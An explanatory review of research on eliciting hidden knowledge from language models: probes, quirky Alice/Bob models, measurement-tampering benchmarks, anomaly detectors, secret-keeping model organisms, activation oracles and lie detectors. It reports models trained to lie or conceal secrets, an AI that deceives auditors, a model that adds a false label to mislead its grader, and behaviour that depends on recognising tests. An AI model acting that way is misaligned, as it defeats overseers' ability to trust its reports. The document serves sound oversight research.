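Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind then proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of questions, so the loss doesn't single out truth as the method requires. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question mentions a cat, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question.

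A further theorem shows that someone could change an imperfect probe's answers to any chosen questions without changing its loss. With the loss above, swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for those questions is enough, as the top and bottom rows of the table illustrate. Farquhar and colleagues use a different change and a version of the loss that they corrected for a bias towards low probabilities. The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training finds them.

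To see what training finds, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. Two standard unsupervised methods, one that looks for the direction of greatest variation in the activations and one that sorts them into two clusters, also found the word instead of the sentiment.

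Nobody would add such words to real data, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a small-scale example of the human simulator, although the researchers note that the probes might only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

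Another experiment avoids that explanation because Alice never states a view on the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt show that she names the topic of a text correctly, except when it is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism and lies about those texts. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, and they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

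Even an ordinary change in wording, telling the model to interpret each question literally, improved accuracy on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. CCS's consistency term also seems to have contributed little, since CCS agreed with the direction of greatest variation more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Supervised probes did well in all these experiments. Alice's opinions were random, so the labels contradicted them about half the time, and the probe learned to ignore them. Training on labels can't have this effect when people's opinions and the truth agree on every training question, so the results are less reassuring about that case.

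Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter tests of consistency to fail in the same way, because a model that can simulate a person's beliefs will represent those beliefs consistently too. *MechELK* (2026), a framework for eliciting knowledge from Llama and Mistral models, still includes a consistency score, which measures how similar the model's "knowledge directions" are when a question is paraphrased. It also measures accuracy against known answers, so it does not rely on consistency alone to identify the truth. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites CCS as early evidence that models represent truth even when their outputs are unreliable, but instead of another probe it proposes a method that answers in sentences.

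### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A stricter test of probes requires a model that has the right answer but reliably gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Every question has two possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The fine-tuning trains each model to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule if the name is "Bob".

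In the addition questions, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69. In the questions about cities, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty, and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". They ranked sums by the size of the smaller number. In the main test, they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the position of an overseer who has labels only for easy cases in which the model is behaving well.

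They measured success with the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance a probe recovered:

Share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, which is the floor. A probe trained and tested with the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best probe scored 0.79, or 75 per cent of the way from the floor to the ceiling, calculated from the unrounded scores. For the move from Alice's contexts to Bob's without the added change in difficulty, the figure was 89 per cent.

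| Probe | Recovered after training on Alice's easy questions | Recovered after training on all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, using both versions of each question | **75%** | – |
| Supervised, using the difference between average activations | 69% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation between the two versions | 54% | 36% |

Unsupervised methods did much worse when their training data included hard questions that nobody can label, even though the ability to learn from such questions should give them an advantage. Varied wording also hurt CCS. On Mistral 7B, one of the models tested, CCS's recovery fell from 67 per cent to about zero when the prompts used many templates instead of one, while the best supervised method fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

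A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either the truth or what the model is about to output, since the two agree there. CCS, an unsupervised method, had one advantage in that it rarely learned to follow the output. Supervised probes sometimes did, especially in later layers, so Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe's margin over guessing is at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. An overseer can apply this rule without any labels for Bob's questions.

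The results behind the averages differed greatly between subjects. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap for hemispheres but only 40 per cent for a set of science questions. For capital cities the figure was −103 per cent. The models had barely learned Bob's rule there, so the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were close together, and a probe only slightly below the floor got a very negative result.

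The right answers were present in Bob's contexts almost as clearly as in Alice's. A probe trained on Bob's contexts with correct labels scored 0.862 in the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. So most of the loss occurred because the right direction was hard to find with only easy, trusted examples.

### Why a planted quirk may be easier to see through

The fine-tuning of these models favored keeping the truth in an accessible form, because it rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared. The models also seem to have learned Bob's rule as an exception. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), models often learned to answer correctly first and only later to treat the two names differently.

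The training method may also have helped the probes. Mallen and colleagues usually trained a small number of added weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. When they retrained all the weights in every model but the largest, the best probe's recovery fell from 76 to 69 per cent. A model that learned an error throughout its original training might be even harder to probe.

The biggest difference from the vault is in the labels. The correct answers to easy sums contradict Bob's rule, so a probe that accepted 34 + 25 = 69 would have a high loss in training. The quirky models test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, but not whether it follows the truth or a human's judgement when both fit all the labels.

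### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that comes closer to this problem. Each case has several measurements of whether something good happened. In a "trusted" set of easy cases, the measurements are always right, so the labels fit both the truth and the measurements. An "untrusted" set includes fake successes, in which every measurement is positive although the outcome was bad. The detector is never given the true outcomes for the untrusted set, and its score is the probability that it rates a real success above a fake one.

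One of the four datasets represents the vault in short Python programs. In each program, a protector and a robber take several actions. The program then measures the hardness and shine of the vault's contents and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints them. In one fake success, the protector alters the vault's functions so that they report the shine and name of a diamond, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

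The other datasets contain stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors, artificial puzzles about edited texts, and code that may pass its tests without being correct. For instance, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass if the only tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Roger and colleagues first trained models to predict the measurements, then tried several ways to find the truth in the models' activations. A probe that detects cases in which the measurements disagree did best on two of the datasets. It is based on the idea that partly successful tampering resembles successful tampering. Another method removes the direction that predicts positive measurements and fits a probe to what remains. They used a model trained on the true outcomes as the upper bound for comparison.

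| Dataset | How well the model predicted individual measurements (AUROC) | Success at detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 0.97 | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Profit stories | 0.92 | The probe for disagreement did best, but was far from the ceiling |
| Edited texts | 0.84 | The probe for disagreement beat the baselines, but was not close to the ceiling |
| Code and tests | 0.77 | No method significantly closed the gap |

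The paper is inconsistent about how close those four methods came to the ceiling on the diamond programs. The clearest warning comes from the profit stories. Probes fitted only to the trusted stories, which were easy cases with correct labels, scored significantly below 0.5 on the hard cases, so they tended to rate successful deceptions above real profits.

The failure on code is harder to interpret because the model may have had little knowledge to find. It predicted the measurements poorly, and even training on the true outcomes did not help it much. In all four datasets, the researchers created the fake successes themselves instead of letting an AI learn to tamper. The probe for disagreement would work poorly against a system whose tampering always succeeded, because there would be no failed attempts to train it on.

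### Checking for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect whether a model produced an output for the usual reason, without translating the model's knowledge. The idea comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano posted in November 2022.

In ordinary footage, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay on camera because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the forecast picture is the same, but this explanation no longer applies because the original atoms did not stay in place. It fails even if the fake is a perfect copy, since the stability of atoms explains only why a diamond survives small disturbances.

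Let *f*(*x*) be a property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will look safe. Its average on trusted data is E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the method estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the causes that explain the ordinary variation in *f*. An unusual input is not an anomaly in this sense if the model handles it in the usual way.

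This could help with ontology mismatch, because overseers would not need to know which part of the network represents "diamond". But they would need a definition of an explanation, and ARC did not have an adequate one. The post also acknowledges there is a good chance nobody will be able to find the explanations even with a definition. A later overview by ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its research programme.

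ARC suggested starting with backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. A backdoor creates a clear difference between two mechanisms, but natural differences can be subtler. A character in a model's story might answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because it represents the character as not knowing it. In the Game of Life, a glider that passes one sensor reaches another, 50 cells away along the diagonal, 200 steps later. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence.

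### Tests of anomaly detection

The experiments on quirky models use statistics in place of explanations. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list *x* for each question. From Alice's easy questions they calculated the average list μ and a table Σ of how its entries vary together. They then scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance:

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

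Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the average, relative to normal variation. If two entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 3 from the average in the first entry alone gives a distance of 0.3, while the same shift in the second alone gives a distance of 3.

The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without training on any examples of Bob. A detector this accurate would still raise many false alarms if tampering were rare. Suppose the scores for normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width, and one case in 1,000 is abnormal. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the abnormal cases would also flag about 15 per cent of the normal ones. In 10,000 cases, the detector would raise 9 correct alarms and about 1,480 false ones.

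The score may also have been too high, because all the trusted examples contained the name "Alice" and a detector could succeed by noticing that the name had changed. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They trained detectors on four Alice-like names and tested them on twelve other names of each kind. The detector they used for this comparison did worse with the extra names, or at least no better, on every set of questions except modular addition.

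They tried many other detectors, but none worked across all models and tasks. One of the better methods averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also used the test questions, without labels, before scoring them. That may be acceptable if overseers can tolerate early incidents and learn from them. A detector meant to catch the first theft has to use only trusted data, and detectors of that kind did modestly worse.

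On questions other than arithmetic, the detectors' average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. In some of these cases the model had not properly learned to treat Bob differently, so there was little to detect. But it had learned this for questions about city populations and review sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly.

For Llama, the method that averaged 0.791 scored 0.806 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 0.766 where they disagree. It was therefore detecting that the model was in Bob's mode, not that the answer was wrong. This fits the original idea, which concerns the reason for an output. But overseers could only treat an alarm as a prompt to investigate, and could not learn from it what had happened to the diamond. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low.

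### When a probe finds more than a model says

A gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's answers can be hard to interpret when the model hasn't been deliberately altered. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with models' answers on two analogy tasks. In one task, a model had to rank passages from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely their rhetoric paralleled a given passage. In the other, it had to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if all the right candidates come first.

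| Method | Rhetorical parallels | Stories with the same proverb |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Prompting the instruction-tuned version of that model | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ranking by distance in the text alone | **0.98** | – |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as knowledge that the small model has but can't use when prompted. The bottom row suggests another explanation. Parallel phrases in a sermon usually stand close together, so a method that uses only their positions beats the probe. The probe could have picked up position from the activations. When the researchers prompted the models, however, they used a fixed list of 20 candidates and shuffled it to remove this cue, so the probe and the prompted model were not doing the same task.

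The probe and the prompted model did equally badly on the stories, which offer a fairer comparison. A better test of the rhetorical task would use wrong candidates that are as close to the original passage as the right ones.

The same problem affects probes that try to detect whether a model saw a test question during training. *Excess Separability* (2026) criticises detectors whose high scores come from comparisons that "a blind classifier can also solve", meaning one with no access to the model. For example, if all the seen questions are older than the unseen ones, a classifier may be able to tell them apart by date. On a comparison where the dates did not differ, one published probe scored only 54.0 for questions that had appeared once in training and 51.9 for those that had appeared twice, on a scale where 50 is guessing.

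### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a fair comparison shows only that the activations contain the information. Testing whether the model uses it requires a different experiment.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe predicts it on new examples | Train the same kind of probe on random labels, and train another classifier on surface cues such as position |
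| The model uses the information | Changing it in the activations changes the output as expected | Make a change of the same size in a random direction |

If a probe can also learn random labels, its accuracy may come from its own ability to memorise. If a classifier given only surface cues does as well as the probe, the probe may not have found anything deeper. Neither control shows whether the rest of the network uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, like the ones that changed an Othello model's predicted moves.

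Probes with similar accuracy can have very different effects when they are used to alter a model's activations. On Bob's hard questions, a standard supervised probe recovered 68 per cent of the gap, and a probe based on the difference between average activations recovered 69 per cent. But when Mallen and colleagues altered the activations, the second probe's direction had a much larger effect on the model's output.

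A failed intervention does not prove that the network doesn't use the information, because it may rely on a second copy. Even if no intervention changes the answer, the information may still matter for ELK. In Bob's contexts, the model has the correct answer but gives a different one, so the correct answer may have no influence on that output, but an overseer would still want to read it.

A more sensible test for a vault predictor would be to shift its activations towards "stolen" and look at its forecasts of other events. If the probe tracks whether the diamond was actually stolen, the predictor should forecast that a guard who opens the vault will find it empty. If the probe tracks only what people believe, the predictor should forecast that the owner will call the police, but that the guard will still find the diamond.

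## Tests of methods that put a model's knowledge into words

Before training a probe, someone has to choose a single property for it to detect and label examples. An overseer who suspects that thieves might use fake diamonds can train a probe to detect fakes, but can't train one to detect a trick that nobody has thought of. The labels also use human concepts, so the probe can't reveal that the model represents the situation with different ones.

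A method that answers in sentences could answer a new question without further training, or describe what a model represents before anyone has asked about it. Such a method is a reporter in ARC's sense, so its answers may translate the model's internal state or only state what anyone would guess from the input.

### Models that keep a secret

To compare such methods, researchers need models whose hidden knowledge they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model organisms, which are models deliberately given a property so that researchers can test their methods on them.

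| Model | Secret | How the model uses it | When someone asks directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word | Never says the word |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in Base64, a code that writes text as other characters | Follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish | Never reveals or decodes it |
| User Gender | The user is female (or male) | Gives advice that suits that gender | Denies knowing |

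Only the coded instruction appears in the prompt. The Taboo word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model must infer it from the hints it learns to give, and the User Gender model infers the gender in a similar way. The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets with tests such as asking a Taboo model for hints about any word. It consistently chose the secret one.

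A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It read a conversation with the secret-keeper, together with the output of one elicitation method, and guessed the secret. The auditor was told in advance what kind of secret to look for, so the experiment tests only whether a method can find the answer when the right question is already known.

Some of the methods were black-box, meaning they used only the model's text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its tendency to keep secrets may not apply. Other methods used the model's activations. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and uses the model's final step to turn them into a probability for every token. This can reveal words that later layers suppress.

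Another internal method used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features for one model much as a crosscoder does for several. People or language models can describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Many features are active at once, and some are active almost everywhere, so the researchers ranked them with this formula:

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/*d*)

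Here *d* is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. In an invented example using natural logarithms, a feature for sentence structure that has an average activation of 10 and is active on half of all tokens scores 6.9. A feature for women's clothing that has an average activation of 3 and is active on one token in a thousand scores 20.7, so the auditor would see it first. Training the dictionary requires no labels, so nobody has to think of "female user" beforehand, but somebody still has to interpret the features.

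In ordinary conversations, the logit lens and the autoencoder usually helped the auditor. They did not help when applied to the original models, so the useful information came from the training that planted the secret. The one exception was a small effect for the coded instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

The more demanding test used prompts that tried to force the secret out, and the models mostly refused to answer them. Prefilling and writing the user's side worked clearly better than the other methods, with success rates above 90 per cent on the model hiding the coded instruction and the one hiding the user's gender. On those two models, internal methods did better than the auditor's unaided guesses but worse than prefilling. Hardly any method worked on Taboo, although prefilling did better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

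Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results of internal methods by noting that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain it. This is less likely in ARC's predictor, which has to take tampering into account to forecast the video. The success of prefilling carries over less well to ARC's case, because it depends on the model having words for its secret and merely tending to withhold them. A model with an unfamiliar ontology might have no such words.

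The results also depended on how the researchers planted the secrets. For an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo models without unrelated conversations, which left a strong trace of the secret in every activation and made the internal methods look unrealistically effective. They later added ten times as much unrelated text.

### Activation oracles

An auditor who receives a list of words or features still has to work out what they mean. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to do this step. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model further trained to take activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

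The researchers first run the model under study on some text and collect its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains the layer's number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add one collected vector *v* to the oracle's own activations *h* at each placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

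The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding the two. If *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the oracle receives (3, 9). Without this step, activations from different layers could be far too strong or too weak.

The training set had about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, a task that needs no human labels and can use any text. In others, it answered questions about hidden instructions that the model had received, such as what tone to adopt, or yes-or-no questions about a text.

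The oracle's training activations included none from secret-keeping models, but it beat every earlier internal method on all three of Cywiński's secrets. It named the Taboo word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59 per cent on the coded instruction, compared with 52 per cent. On the coded instruction it fell short of prefilling, a black-box method that had scored more than 90 per cent, but it matched or beat the best black-box method on the other two secrets.

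Still, the oracle was wrong about the Taboo word four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses incorrectly and, because it wasn't trained to express doubt, usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low. An overseer who asked whether the diamond was safe would get a clear answer whether or not it was correct.

### Translating or guessing

An oracle trained to predict neighbouring tokens learns to reconstruct text from activations. It could therefore answer many questions by recovering the input and reasoning about it, which researchers call text inversion. An overseer who already has the input gains nothing from this. Text inversion is also close to what ARC's human simulator does, except that another language model, rather than a simulated human, draws the conclusions.

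*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier explainers of this kind convey more than the input text does. On some standard tests, which ask for facts such as a country's currency, an explainer trained on questions about hidden instructions averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B. The same language model also averaged 0.64 when given only the text. The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This scored 0.82 on the currency questions, compared with 0.79 for the explainer. A method can therefore score well on such tests without any insight into the model.

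A better test is whether the explainer can report information that the model has but the input text does not contain. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of people they had invented. They then gave the model an input that mentioned only a person's name, and the explainer had to report a fact about that person from the model's activations. In one version, the facts matched the associations of each name, so someone with a Spanish-sounding name might come from Spain. A second version shuffled the facts among the people, and a third used invented countries, foods and games.

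| Facts about the invented people | Country correct, from the text alone | Country correct, from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | **0.72** |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Wholly invented | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With activations from the model that had learned shuffled facts, the explainer agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled ones. It was mostly reporting what the names suggested, so its score of 0.72 when the facts matched the names is not good evidence of successful translation.

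The researchers also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the explainer but not to the model under study. The activations could not contain the facts, so a faithful translator should have scored zero. The explainer still gave the correct invented favourite food 45 per cent of the time, because it had identified the name and produced the fact from its own training.

Some of these failures may have another cause. A model can store a fact in its weights without that fact appearing in its activations when it reads a name, and an explainer can't put into words what the activations don't contain. In a larger version of the invented world, where each question had at most ten possible answers, even an ordinary probe trained on the model's activations got only 18 to 38 per cent of answers right.

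Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts about 100 invented people. Their oracles had never seen the facts. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with it, and reached 35 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Guessing from names can't easily explain the improvement, so the oracles do seem to read something from the activations. But on the open models, an overseer would still get wrong answers about 86 per cent of the time, in the same confident style as the correct ones.

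### Fewer inventions, more detail

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce two common faults: invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. They thought the original questions about hidden instructions encouraged both, because the activations often did not contain the answers. They therefore had a second language model split a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) into two parts. The second model then wrote a question about the later part that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but might be answerable from the earlier part's activations.

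The new questions gave the largest single gain on the new collection of tests, raising the score from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The full set of changes, which included reading five neighbouring layers, reached 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details rose from about 69 to 85 per cent. However, further training on particular difficult tasks did not make the oracles better than linear probes.

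A check that takes little compute helped more when an overseer needed one specific fact. On the Taboo task, a single answer from the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then took ten answers per case and accepted the result only if at least eight agreed. They accepted an answer in 19.4 per cent of cases, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 cases, the overseer would receive about 183 correct words and 11 wrong ones, and no answer for the other 806.

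Agreement of this kind filters out random guesses but not a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer about an undetectable theft all ten times.

### Whether the model believed what it hid

These tests assume that a secret-keeping model knows its secret while denying it. Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this holds for many existing models. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex without believing or disbelieving it. Either way, there would be no lie to detect. In *Did you lie?* (2026), they examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

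The researchers trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter language models that write out their reasoning. Some concealed the user's gender, some underperformed on maths questions in English, and others had hidden habits such as inventing academic citations. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model expressed the relevant belief in its written reasoning but denied it in its final answer. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denied it in its answer.

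Since the training had included such reasoning, the model might only have been repeating it. The researchers therefore also gave two types of model new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The new gender models used the intended gender in 60 per cent of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent when built on Qwen 3.6. Cywiński's female model had treated the user as male in 23 per cent of them, so a method that failed to find "female" in that model may sometimes have been right.

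Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors. One was a language model that judged the written reasoning and the answer. The other three did not read the reasoning, and the table gives their median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
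|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | **0.65** |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

To test detectors on instructed lies, the researchers told models to give false answers to trivia questions that they could answer correctly. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This supports the idea that stronger models represent their own dishonesty more clearly, but the test covered only lies that models were told to tell.

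The three detectors in the table did far worse on trained lies. Part of the problem was the choice of threshold. The deception probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 75 per cent of the time, but its threshold had been set on ordinary text, with a target of 1 per cent false alarms. A detector that catches only 5 per cent of lies at that false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The choice of threshold had also inflated an earlier result for this probe. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold in the published code, the share of lies the probe caught fell from at least 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

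The judge of written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. This kind of selection is hard to avoid, since researchers must detect a model's real belief somewhere to prove that it is lying. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, which excludes lies about the vault's undetectable theft. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help alongside other tools in an audit.

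### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer might instead fine-tune the model on its own answers to many related questions, choosing the set of answers that fits together best. This would require no human labels, and the resulting model would answer in words.

Training a model to answer consistently should make it more accurate if its answers are usually right already, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. Suppose a model answers three differently worded versions of one question, and each answer has a 0.8 probability of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90, so training on the majority answer makes the model more accurate. If each answer has only a 0.3 probability of being right, the probability for the majority falls to about 0.22, and the same training makes the model less accurate.

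If accuracy improved on questions with known answers, that would show that the model tended towards truth on those questions. As with contrast-consistent search, it would not show what happens on questions where human opinion differs from the truth. Fine-tuning may also remove the disagreement between answers that would have alerted an overseer.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers can obtain from the text, which limits what they can learn to report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for answers. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector *h* into a few short paragraphs, *z*. The reconstructor, which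 has only the earlier layers, reads *z* and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes this error small:

‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

The researchers first trained the pair on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, because otherwise the verbaliser produced nonsense. After this first stage, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and after full training they accounted for 60 to 80 per cent. A fact that the network stores weakly could easily be in the variance that is still unaccounted for.

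ARC objected to a similar idea in its 2022 prize because a reporter could hide a code in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information does not seem to depend on the exact wording.

But ARC also worried that a model could hide a code in its choice of which facts to state, and the descriptions contain something similar, since they often include false details. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Deleting false claims related to the topic harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. A false statement can therefore help the reconstructor, and training rewards it when it does.

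The reward also does not clearly favour descriptions of the model's thoughts over descriptions of its input. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model under study, so it could recompute much of the activation from a description that just quoted the input. Showing that the descriptions capture more than the input requires evidence other than the training score.

Some of the evidence comes from interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with the related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half of the couplets changed as intended,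 most often ending in "mouse" or "house". They also gave the model hidden text offering a reward for even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. That edit contained no numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the situation rather than just promoting a word.

### Audits of deployed models

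Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used these descriptions to look for cases where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Some of these cases could be confirmed more fully than others.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an English message in Russian | It had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before it replied | The researchers found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
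| Reported 491 when a rigged tool had returned 492, without mentioning the conflict | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | A separate analysis of the model's features traced the answer to the earlier calculation |
| Used a macro (a stored set of commands) against instructions, and added a label stating that it had not | It was trying to mislead whoever graded the task | The code shows that the label was false, but not why the model added it |
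| Declined to blackmail an engineer in a staged scenario | It suspected a test | No direct check exists |

The Russian case is the most convincing because the description led to a hypothesis that people could check against the training data. In the macro case, an overseer could have caught the false label by reading the code, and the description adds only a motive, which nobody can verify.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect evidence to study whether a model suspected it was being tested. They took 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if the description of any of them referred to a test. Evaluations were counted as aware more often than ordinary use, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 were counted as aware, and both were discussions about designing evaluations. The rate fell when the researchers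 rewrote test scenarios to look more realistic.

A simulator could still pass both of these checks, because a verbaliser that recovered the text of an artificial scenario might describe it as a test from the text alone. The researchers' other check is stronger because it keeps the text the same. They shifted the model's activations towards or away from awareness of evaluation, and the descriptions changed in the expected direction. This shows that the descriptions depend on the activations as well as the text, but not how often they are accurate for an unaltered model.

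### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations* takes a more restricted approach and asks which single words a model is disposed to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues improve on the logit lens, which gives unreadable results in earlier layers because those layers encode information differently from the last one. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix *J*, and the lens reads an activation *h* as:

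word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* turns it into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the lens averages effects across texts, it detects directions that make "rabbit" a more likely output in most of them. If a direction raises the score for "rabbit" by 3 in one kind of text and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it.

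When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". Removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully where it otherwise had not, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the tests.

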